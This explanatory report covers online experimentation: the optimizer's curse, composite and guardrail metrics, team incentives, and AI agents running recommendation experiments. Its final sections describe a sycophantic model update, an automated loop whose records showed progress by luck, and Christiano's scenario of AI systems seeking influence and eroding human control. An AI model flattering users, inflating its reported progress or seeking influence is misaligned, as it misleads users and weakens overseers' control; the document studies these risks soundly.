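| 10,000 | 0.00 | 172 |

With normally distributed effects, tests of 1,000 ideas are too noisy to identify the few good ones, so the firm adopts almost nothing. With rare successes, the total keeps rising, but the results are much less certain because a firm that tests 1,000 ideas has a 37% chance of finding no success.

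Sudijono and colleagues' advice does not depend on fat tails, because they assumed the average idea at Netflix was not much worse than the current version. If the average effect, m, is zero, small tests work well even when effects are normally distributed. If m is clearly negative, a small test rarely provides enough evidence to overcome the low expectations. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact formula for the value of a test when effects are normally distributed and, under certain assumptions about costs, a simple rule for its best size.

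Real effects seem to have fatter tails than the normal curve. In Deng and colleagues' split tests, the largest effects shrank least, and in Meta's retests, the method that shrinks extreme results less did better. Both findings come from changes that people designed for mature products. A thousand AI rewrites of one email may contain no breakthrough. Hu and Tang found extreme results among AI-written instructions, but these were catastrophic failures, which give no reason to test more ideas.

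Part of the disagreement is about whether a test is meant to guide adoption or to predict earnings. A small test can justify adopting an idea that costs nothing to launch, even if the result is far too noisy to predict what the idea will earn. A firm that searches widely can therefore use small tests to find promising ideas and reserve larger confirmation tests for those that are expensive to launch or whose gains it plans to include in a budget.

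## Composite metrics and guardrail metrics

Shrinkage, retests and higher thresholds deal mainly with luck. To reduce metric error, a firm has to change what it measures. It can combine several metrics into an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single score it uses to decide experiments. It can also add guardrail metrics, such as cancellations or page-loading time, which a new version must not worsen by more than a set amount.

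### Building an overall evaluation criterion

The meal-kit company wants lasting profit but can't wait a year for each test's result, so it needs measures available within weeks that predict profit. Suppose it chooses clicks and orders of a second box, and past tests suggest weights of $2 per click and $25 per second box. The table compares two emails.

| Email | Clicks | Second boxes | Composite score per recipient |
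|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6% | 0.40% | 19.2 cents |
| B | 4.0% | 0.50% | 20.5 cents |

Email A got more clicks, but email B has the higher composite score. Before relying on these weights, the company should use past tests that played no part in setting them to check whether emails with higher composite scores went on to earn more.

A composite averages out only the errors that its parts do not share. Suppose four metrics would each correlate 0.5 with profit if data were unlimited. Their average correlates 0.76 with profit if their errors are independent, but 0.57 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another. When a firm picks the top scorer among 100 candidates, the winner's expected profit is 1.25 standard deviations above average with a single metric, 1.4 with the composite whose errors are correlated, and 1.9 with the composite whose errors are independent. A steep discount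 raises opens, clicks and first orders together, so adding up those three would mostly count the same error three times.

A composite metric also has practical drawbacks. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) point out in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* that designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the company. A large company may have businesses too different for a single score, and staff may struggle to interpret a complicated formula.

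### The Bing ranking bug

During an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the top goals of Bing's executives were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug counted as a large improvement on the nearest short-term measures of both.

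Users who could not find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which increases revenue until customers leave.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users in each group depends on the experiment's design, so it can't show which version is better. Queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. If a bug raised queries per session by 12% and lowered sessions per user by 1%, total queries would still rise by about 11%.

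Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its OEC. Kohavi and colleagues still want revenue to rise, but only if engagement measures such as sessions per user do not get worse.

A large revenue gain can be real. Kohavi's later book with the same main title, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for Bing's advertisement titles that set off an alert because revenue was suspiciously high. Revenue had in fact increased by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. The result held up in repeated tests, and key measures of user experience did not worsen significantly. Revenue rose in both experiments, so Bing needed other metrics to distinguish an improvement from a fault.

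### Learning the weights from past experiments

A firm with many past tests can estimate the weights instead of guessing them. For each test, it records the effect on a short-term metric, or proxy, and the effect on the long-term outcome. With one proxy, the weight is the slope of a line through these points:

weight = covariance of the two effects / variance of the effect on the proxy

The calculation goes wrong because the same customers supply both numbers. Keen customers click more and spend more. If one group has more of them by chance, both clicks and profit will be higher in that group, even if the new email changed nothing. If clicks and profit have a correlation of 0.4 across customers, their measured effects will also have a correlation of about 0.4 across hundreds of tests of emails that have no effect.

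Suppose more enticing email subject lines increase clicks but reduce profit. The true effects on clicks have a variance of 1 and a covariance with profit of −0.2, so the correct weight on clicks is −0.2. If sampling noise adds 1 to the variance and 0.5 to the covariance, the estimated weight is (−0.2 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = +0.15, and the company will reward the subject lines that cost it money. Running more tests of the same size will only make the company more confident in the wrong weight. Tests ten times as large would give a weight of −0.14, which at least has the right sign.

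Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, found this problem at Netflix. They plotted the effects on a short-term metric against those on a long-term metric for 96 comparisons. The slope was about 50% larger with one million users from each experiment than with 15 million. Their correction estimates the noise covariance from individual users' data and subtracts it. This reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63%, but the benchmark was the same method's estimate from the full data, so an error common to both estimates would not have shown up.

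Even with correct weights, a composite metric captures only the part of a change's effect that works through the chosen proxies. If an email damages the brand without affecting clicks or second boxes, the composite score will be too high.

### When removing the noise makes the choice worse

Netflix's correction gives better weights, but it may not help a firm pick the best proxy from a list. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the fashion retailer Zalando and 69 possible proxies for profit, most of them composites. The median experiment had 2.25 million customers per group, yet only about 10% of the variance in measured profit effects came from true differences.

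An exact correction can lead to a worse choice. Suppose proxy A's true covariance with profit is 1.0 and proxy B's is 0.8, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A's and 0.4 to B's. The measured figures are 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared noise shrinks the gap to 0.2. But it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of experiments, so the firm would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the corrected figures as reliably as the measured ones.

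The shared noise helps here because it is larger for the better proxy. At Zalando, proxies with more shared noise tended to be better, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Provenzano measured how good each proxy was by splitting each experiment's customers at random and comparing the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on profit in the other, so that no customer's luck could influence both.

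In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of proxy pairs correctly. Two methods that removed all the shared noise ordered 73% and 64% correctly. The best method, which corrected only for noise in the proxy, reached 85%. When Provenzano set the shared noise to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60% and most of the corrections did better. The methods ranked in much the same order in tests on held-out experiments, but no single difference was statistically significant.

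The enticing subject lines are the opposite case, because there the shared noise hides a harmful relationship. A firm should therefore use the split-customer check on its own experiments before deciding how much noise to remove. It should also judge proxies on different customers from those used to make the launch decisions. At Zalando, the uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the profit from launching on each proxy when the decisions and the profit were based on the same customers. The correlation was 0.25 when they were based on different customers.

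### Comparing launch rules at Netflix

A proxy is useful if it leads to good launches. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, a Netflix paper from February 2025, proposes comparing complete launch rules by the total long-term gain each would have produced in past tests. The method extends cross-fitting to many experiments. It splits each experiment's users into groups, uses the rule to choose a winner from the data on all but one group, and measures the winner's long-term outcome in the group left out. It repeats this for every group and averages the results.

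Because the choice and the outcome measurement use data from different users, noise shared by the proxy and the outcome can't make a bad proxy look good. The estimate is slightly pessimistic because the rule chooses using less data than it would in practice. Using more groups reduces this bias.

Netflix applied the method to 123 past tests of changes meant to increase engagement. Its existing rule was to launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in an old proxy. One alternative was to do the same with a new proxy. The other was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy if either proxy showed a significant gain. Without splitting the users, the either-proxy rule looked far better than the rule based on the new proxy alone. With splitting, the two looked about equally good, and both beat the existing rule.

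Netflix estimated that the either-proxy rule would have increased the total long-term gain by more than 33%, and adopted it. The evidence was not conclusive, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. The researchers had also tried several other rules on the same tests, so the 33% estimate may be somewhat too high. But the change was easy to make, so strong evidence was less important.

The paper also gives a formula for the expected gain from launching whenever the proxy rises. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, this gain is proportional to r × √h, the same combination as in the choice among emails. Here r is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and h is the proxy's shrinkage factor. At Zalando, h was about 0.10 for profit and 0.76 for the median proxy. By this formula, launching based on a typical proxy would produce a larger expected gain than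 launching based on measured profit if the proxy's r were above 0.37.

### How a guardrail test works

A composite score lets a large gain on one metric make up for a loss on another, while a guardrail limits how large that loss can be. Suppose 0.5% of recipients unsubscribe after the meal-kit company's current email, and the company will accept a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points.

The firm could block a new email only if the test shows a significant rise in unsubscribes. Or it could use a non-inferiority test and launch the email only if the rise is significantly below 0.1 points. The table shows how often each rule makes a mistake with one-sided tests at the 5% level.

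| Rule | Recipients per email | Harmless emails blocked | Emails with a true rise of 0.1 points allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if significantly worse | 25,000 | 5% | 52% |
| Launch if significantly within the limit | 25,000 | 52% | 5% |
| Block if significantly worse | 62,000 | 5% | 20% |
| Launch if significantly within the limit | 62,000 | 20% | 5% |

In a small test, finding no significant harm is weak evidence that an email is safe. The non-inferiority test protects customers better, but it blocks many harmless emails unless the sample is large.

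Extra guardrails make these problems worse. If the company has ten independent guardrails and each raises a false alarm 5% of the time, 40% of harmless emails will fail at least one. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% for each guardrail brings this down to 5%. But with 25,000 recipients per email, the unsubscribe test would then miss 84% of emails that raise the unsubscribe rate by 0.1 points.

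### Published rules at Spotify and Airbnb

Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* sets out the company's standard rule. Spotify recommends launching a change only if the test meets all four conditions:

- At least one success metric improves significantly.
- Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test.
- No metric shows a significant deterioration.
- No check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as an unexpected number of users in one group.

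In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, in case people switch from podcasts to music. The share of users whose app crashes must also not rise significantly.

A change can pass the guardrail limits in the second condition but still fail the rule because of the third. A very large test may detect a statistically significant loss in a metric even when the loss is well within its limit.

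Extra success metrics give a useless change more chances to pass, so Spotify applies a stricter significance level when there are several. Guardrails don't need this adjustment because a change has to pass all of them, but for the same reason they need more power. If each of ten independent guardrails has 80% power, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time. To keep the chance of launching a good change at 80% or more, Spotify's formula requires about 98% power for each guardrail and for the success metric. For the guardrails, this takes about 2.3 times as many users as 80% power does.

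Airbnb uses guardrails to stop one team's improvement from harming another team's results. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three checks:

- The measured loss on a metric must not exceed a threshold.
- The standard error must be below a fraction of that threshold, for example 0.8.
- For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant loss triggers a review, however small.

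The example fraction of 0.8 still allows a fairly noisy test. With a standard error at that limit, a harmless change would exceed the threshold 11% of the time, and a change whose true loss equals the threshold would pass the first check half the time. Airbnb can tolerate some false alarms because a failed check leads the affected teams to review the change and doesn't automatically block it.

### Measuring content with language models

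Some harms don't appear in click or purchase data. For example, a social media platform has to label content to find out whether a new ranking system shows people more harmful material. Language models can do this more cheaply than people, but labelling enough content for every experiment is still expensive.

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Pinterest has used since January 2026 to estimate the share of views that go to a given type of content, such as recipes or AI-generated content. An earlier Pinterest paper describes using the underlying labelling system to measure content that breaks the platform's rules.

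Pinterest already has a machine-learning model that scores how likely each item is to belong to a category. Pinterest divides these scores into ranges, and a language model labels a sample of items from the whole platform to estimate what percentage of items in each range belong. Pinterest then applies those percentages to the views in each experiment. Suppose 90% of views go to low-scoring items, of which 1% belong to the category. Another 8% go to medium-scoring items, of which 20% belong, and 2% go to high-scoring items, of which 80% belong. The category's estimated share of views is 0.9 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 4.1%.

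The system covers about 100 experiments a day with no extra labelling. In about 300 audits, its 95% confidence interval contained the language model's direct estimate 92% of the time. These audits can't reveal mistakes in the language model's labels, because both estimates depend on those labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Pinterest checks the labels separately.

The method may also overstate the benefit of changes that act on the scores it uses. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores. The method estimated that views of the two target categories fell by 27% and 36%, while direct labelling put the falls at 19% and 24%. Chance could explain part of the difference, but the filter would also miss items that belong to a category and have low scores, and the method would tend to undercount those items.

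To detect small changes, Pinterest counts the days on which the new version has a lower share than the old one. In one experiment, this method detected a significant fall of about 4%, which a single round of direct labelling could not distinguish from zero. The test treats the days as independent, although the same users stay in each group, so a chance difference between the groups could persist for the whole experiment. The researchers found no false alarm in an experiment that should not have changed the content, but one experiment is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur.

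### What happens with thousands of candidates

Guardrail metrics protect only the qualities they measure. For example, the tests OpenAI required before the GPT-4o update did not measure sycophancy, so setting limits on the existing metrics could not have caught it directly.

Choosing from more candidates also tends to bring the winner's harm closer to the guardrail limits. Suppose bigger discounts bring more clicks and more cancellations, and the cancellation guardrail in effect bans discounts above 30%. A language model writes offers with discounts spread evenly between 0% and 50%, and the company adopts the permitted offer with the most clicks. The winner's discount averages about 25% with ten drafts and 29.95% with a thousand. If several metrics have this kind of trade-off with clicks, the winner may fall just within every limit. The company can discourage this by subtracting the cost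 of cancellations from the score, so that harm within the limit also lowers an offer's score.

A second problem is that some harmful candidates pass by luck, when a test underestimates their harm. Suppose one draft in ten makes a misleading promise that raises its click score by two standard deviations and its unsubscribe rate by 0.1 points. The guardrail stops 95% of these drafts and, for simplicity, never stops a harmless one. The company measures clicks without noise and adopts the highest-scoring draft that passes.

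| Drafts tested | Chance of adopting a misleading draft |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 77% |

The guardrail is equally accurate in every row. A misleading draft rarely gets through when the company tests ten, but about five get through when it tests a thousand, and their extra clicks put them near the top of the ranking. The guardrail still helps at that scale, since without it the company would adopt a misleading draft 99% of the time.

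A second test of the guardrail metric works well against this kind of luck. If the company retests the top scorer on new recipients, and moves on to the next-highest scorer whenever a draft fails, the chance of adopting a misleading draft from a thousand falls from 44% to about 3%. Only a few finalists need retesting, so the company can use a large sample.

These figures come from simple models of selection. Real AI-generated candidates may end up just inside the limits more or less often, depending on how closely gains and harms are linked. A firm can check this link by plotting its past winners against each guardrail.

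### Revision, holdouts and human review

Firms can revise a metric when they find a new way it fails, as Bing did with sessions per user. They also need to recheck the weights when the source of candidates changes. Netflix evaluated its new rule on past tests that resembled the ones it planned to run. A company that has tested only a copywriter's emails has no comparable tests of emails written by a language model, which may raise clicks in ways that the old weights do not reflect. It could follow a random sample of AI-written emails, including some with low composite scores, until their profit is known, and then re-estimate the weights.

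A long-term holdout group can reveal harm that accumulates over many launches. If each of 20 launches lowers retention by 0.2%, and the guardrail allows a drop of up to 0.25%, every launch can pass while retention falls by almost 4% in total. If half of all users normally stay, a holdout group of 20,000 would show that loss clearly. Pinterest also applies its content measurements to a company-wide holdout.

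Human reviewers can consider problems that no metric covers, but this helps only if they have the power to stop a launch. According to InfoQ, Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month, and about five of those did not go ahead after review. The other 20 or so may have been false alarms or losses that the teams thought worth accepting. OpenAI's staff had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the company launched it because the metrics were good.

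Airbnb's reviewers are most likely to see changes that have failed a check, so a candidate just inside every limit could escape review. A firm that selects from thousands of AI-generated options should therefore have someone examine the winner even when it passes every check. At the meal-kit company, that person would read the one winning email and consider whether a customer would feel misled by it.

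## How a firm's habits widen or narrow the gap

If the meal-kit company credits teams with the measured gains of whatever they launch, the email team has little reason to ask for a review or a retest. A reviewer who rejects the winning email, or a retest that lowers its score, would reduce the team's reported success. The company then adds up the inflated gains in its annual report and bases budgets and promotions on the totals. Over several years, money and authority can shift to the teams whose gains are most exaggerated.

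### Paying teams for measured gains

A team usually knows more about its own idea than its managers do. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* models a contract between a firm and a product team that has this advantage. If tests revealed an idea's quality perfectly, the firm could pay the team a share of the long-run value. Because tests are noisy, rewarding successful launches also encourages teams to test weak ideas that might succeed by luck.

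The reward can also change how teams test. *Rewarding Noise* (2026) argues that low statistical power can result from incentives, because a team rewarded for measured gains does better with many imprecise tests than with a few precise ones. The paper tests its model on data from a part of Amazon that changed its scoring in 2024, from crediting teams with roughly their raw measured gains to crediting them with posterior means, which are shrunken estimates like those in the normal model.

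Suppose a team's ideas have no effect, and the firm credits it with every statistically significant gain. If the team uses all its traffic for one test, its expected credit is 0.058 standard errors. If it splits the traffic among 100 tests, each standard error is ten times as large and the team has 100 chances, so its expected credit is 1,000 times as large. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the credit by 87%, but the team can make up for that by splitting the same traffic among four times as many tests.

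*Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) proves a general version of this. For any fixed significance threshold and traffic budget, a team can divide its traffic in a way that gives the firm no value, even when dividing it differently would have given the firm a great deal. This is a worst case, and a team that runs many small tests isn't necessarily exploiting the rules. Sudijono and colleagues recommended many small tests for Netflix, assuming that its average idea is not much worse than the current product.

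The paper proposes reserving a separate group of users whose results determine the team's credit but play no part in the launch decision. A useless idea then earns no credit on average, however the team divides its tests. The reserved users can't be used to find good ideas, but the paper proves that this loss is limited. Shrinkage doesn't require reserving users, but it is less secure. If the firm shrinks every team's gains using the company-wide average, a team that knows its ideas are worse than average still gets too much credit.

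Bing has used a similar rule, which Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their book on online experiments. A team of several hundred people aimed to improve one overall metric by 2% a year. The team tested thousands of changes, and some were bound to look good by chance. Once an idea had succeeded, perhaps after several revisions, Bing ran a "certification" experiment on the final version alone and counted only the gain in that experiment towards the 2%. This removes the bias as long as the team cannot repeat the certification until it gets a good result.

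### Promoting people on their results

A firm that promotes the manager with the best results is also picking the highest of many noisy scores. That manager's record includes some luck, which does not carry over to the new job. Arbuzov gives this as part of the explanation for the Peter principle, the idea that people rise to jobs they do badly.

If luck varies equally across managers, the top performer is still the best bet. This may not be true when some managers' results depend much more on luck than others'. Suppose a manager's result is skill plus luck, and skill has a standard deviation of one. Nine managers in ten run steady products, where luck also has a standard deviation of one. The tenth runs a volatile product, where luck has a standard deviation of five.

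| Manager's result | Chance that the product is volatile | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.23 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.25 |

In the example, a manager with a result of 6 is probably less skilled than one with a result of 2. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this argument in 2012, and a project outline from Warwick Business School applies it to the business press, which tends to treat the most successful people and firms as the most skilful and urge others to imitate them. The firm in the example could avoid this mistake by shrinking each manager's result by an amount that depends on the product, as it would with test scores of unequal precision.

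Repeated selection does not always correct the error. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that when a firm keeps removing the weakest performers, the average skill of those who remain can rise and then fall. This can happen when luck has a heavy tail and persists from one period to the next, because most of the people who survive many rounds are then those with extreme luck.

These effects reinforce one another. A manager whose team runs small, noisy tests is more likely to have an extreme record, good or bad. If the firm promotes the manager with the best record, that person may help decide which metrics count and whom to promote next. Arbuzov's model includes a similar loop in hiring, in which a team that chooses its own replacements passes its preferences on to the next hiring panel.

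### What a habit of testing prevents

Firms that don't run experiments can exaggerate their results more than firms that do. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that many organisations judge success by the percentage of a plan they delivered, whether or not it helped anyone. O'Reilly's *The Sobering Truth About the Impact of Your Business Ideas* suggests that so many projects appear to work because measurements are flexible and incentives to show success are strong. A randomised test may somewhat overstate a project's effect, but it can also show that a favoured project did nothing.

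Bing spent more than $25 million adding results from Facebook and Twitter to its search pages. It abandoned the strategy after about two years of experiments showed no significant effect on key metrics. Because many versions had failed, Bing had stronger evidence against the strategy than one failed test would have provided.

Tests can also save ideas that senior staff dislike. At Amazon, the engineer Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's shopping cart. A senior vice-president thought it would distract people from paying and forbade further work. Linden tested it anyway, and by his account it won by such a wide margin that Amazon launched it urgently. Linden gives no figures, and the test vindicated him, but a gain as large as he describes is hard to attribute to luck.

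Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metrics they were meant to improve. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* therefore treats protection from poor product decisions as a main purpose of testing, and judges experiments by what teams learn as well as by whether the tested change wins. A team that gets credit for stopping a harmful change has less reason to search for a flattering result.

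### When AI runs most of the loop

AI systems now carry out much of this process at several large firms, especially for recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube uses Google's Gemini models. One AI agent proposes changes to the ranking model, writes the code and scores the changes on past data. A second chooses which changes to test on users, runs the tests and drops the unpromising changes. Engineers supply the first idea and review the final metrics. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten under the manual process, and the language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

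On one major part of YouTube, the system produced seven improvements, four of which significantly raised a metric for YouTube as a whole, by 0.05% or 0.06%. If a hundred useless changes were tested this precisely, the best would appear to raise that metric by about 0.04% to 0.06%, so luck could account for much of the measured gain. Luck is a weaker explanation for the gains on that part of the site alone, which reached 0.21%, because the best of a hundred useless changes would typically appear to gain 0.06% to 0.10% there.

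Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, takes ideas to live tests in a similar way. *AgentX* (2026) reports that in three weeks, three AI workers turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready to launch, which together raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. Severe harm to a guardrail metric blocks a change, while moderate harm sends it to human review. A change with a large enough benefit can go ahead as an exception. This avoids rejecting good changes over small losses, but exceptions will tend to go to changes whose benefits the test overstated. Retesting those changes before launch would reduce that risk.

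At NetEase, a Chinese games company, an AI system improves recommendations in a gaming-community app. In *AutoLR*, Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) identify a problem they call the "KEEP ratchet". The system kept any change that raised the offline score by more than a fixed amount, and built later changes on top of it. It needed only one training run to accept a change, and its optional check for random variation between runs was switched off. A lucky change could therefore become part of the baseline, and the record would show steady progress whether or not the model had improved.

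The system completed 1,586 evaluations and kept about 70 changes. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell how many of these passed by luck, because they have too few repeated runs. The surviving records do not give the passing threshold for every change, so the researchers use 0.001 as a reference. If that was the threshold and random variation had a standard deviation of 0.0005, useless changes would pass 2.3% of the time, which could account for about half of the changes kept. The researchers recommend that the system confirm a gain with a second run before changing the baseline. Engineers still choose which changes go to a live test and approve every full launch, so the immediate harm is wasted effort rather than a worse product.

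Zhang and colleagues add up the measured gains from nine live launches at NetEase to get a 10.83% rise in viewing time. They warn that this total is only descriptive. It combines two different feeds and has no confidence intervals, and all nine launches had positive results. Someone who used the figure in a budget without the warning would probably expect too much.

Other systems differ in how much they leave to AI. In *RecSys Factory*, Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) describe a platform at Tencent that lets AI agents act only at fixed decision points and asks people for approval through the company's messaging system. They had tried the approval step in only 16 runs over eight days. In *CORAL* (2026), an agent continually changes a live recommendation system and adapts to the measured effects.

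### Christiano's argument

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this kind of selection could gradually weaken people's control over society if they fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users intend. In the comments, he said his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

He starts from the fact that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. To help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, the campaign has to understand what it is doing and why that would help. AI can try far more strategies than people, so it will increase the advantage that easily measured goals already have.

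People will use measures such as profit, reported crime and reported satisfaction to direct this power, and Christiano expects these measures to diverge from what people care about. A company could eventually raise profits mainly by manipulating customers, and a police force could reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people will notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, improving the measures will itself depend on trial and error by AI, judged against some other easily measured goal. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

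YouTube's system already does a little of this repair work. One of its agents rewrites the reward, the formula that defines which outcomes the ranking model optimizes for, and YouTube then judges the new formula by business metrics. People still choose those metrics and review the results, so this example shows the mechanism but not a loss of control.

The second half of the essay describes a more sudden failure. Training could produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well because that is a good way to gain influence, and selection would favour them until they no longer needed to cooperate. This can happen even if the test has no noise and the metric never rewards the wrong behaviour during training.

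### The case against, and where the sides part

The optimizer's curse alone does not lead to Christiano's outcome, because when errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner is still better than the average candidate. A decline requires another form of Goodhart's law, such as when a metric rewards manipulation.

People also tend to notice when optimisation produces nonsense. The mathematician George Dantzig once had a computer plan his diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, got a plan with 200 bouillon cubes a day, and eventually gave up. Firms correct themselves in similar ways. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have teams that choose, check and revise metrics, for example when click rates prove too easy to exploit. Customers who feel cheated can leave, which lowers profits, and a holdout group can show that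 most of a year's reported gains were not real. But Dantzig could reject each diet before eating it, whereas an automated system may act before anyone checks its choice, and its mistakes may be harder to recognise than his computer's were.

Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano's essay, accepted that people could lose control but doubted that a long period of slow decline would be stable. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse problems such as manipulation for clicks on Facebook. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future.

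Much of the disagreement depends on whether different products' metrics have the same errors. Suppose each of 100 launches changes customers' trust by 0.1 points. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, the total is typically about one point in either direction. If every metric favors launches that lower trust, the total loss is ten points. Competition also protects people less when rivals make the same mistakes. If ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their errors are independent, only about one good applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same screening model, one in five is. Kim and colleagues found that language models often share errors, but they did not measure whether firms' metrics affect customers in the same direction.

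Who bears the harm also matters. If an email brings in customers who soon cancel, the meal-kit company loses money and has a reason to fix its metric. A misleading social media post can gain its author an audience while harming strangers, so higher profits would not reveal a problem. In El and Zou's experiment, training for engagement made one model's posts more misleading but not the other's, which suggests this harm is possible but not inevitable. Harm to the firm can also go unnoticed for a long time because profits vary so much for other reasons.

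Corrections also depend on someone measuring the outcome later. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days because the behaviour was obvious to users, but a slow loss of trust would not have produced such a quick reaction. Bing's certification experiments check whether a gain is real, but they use the same metric, so they cannot show whether that metric measures the right thing. NetEase did not keep complete records linking its offline candidates to the versions it tested on users, so it cannot check how well its offline scores predicted live results. A firm could test both sides' expectations by following a random sample of its AI-selected launches for a year, including their effects on people who are not its customers.
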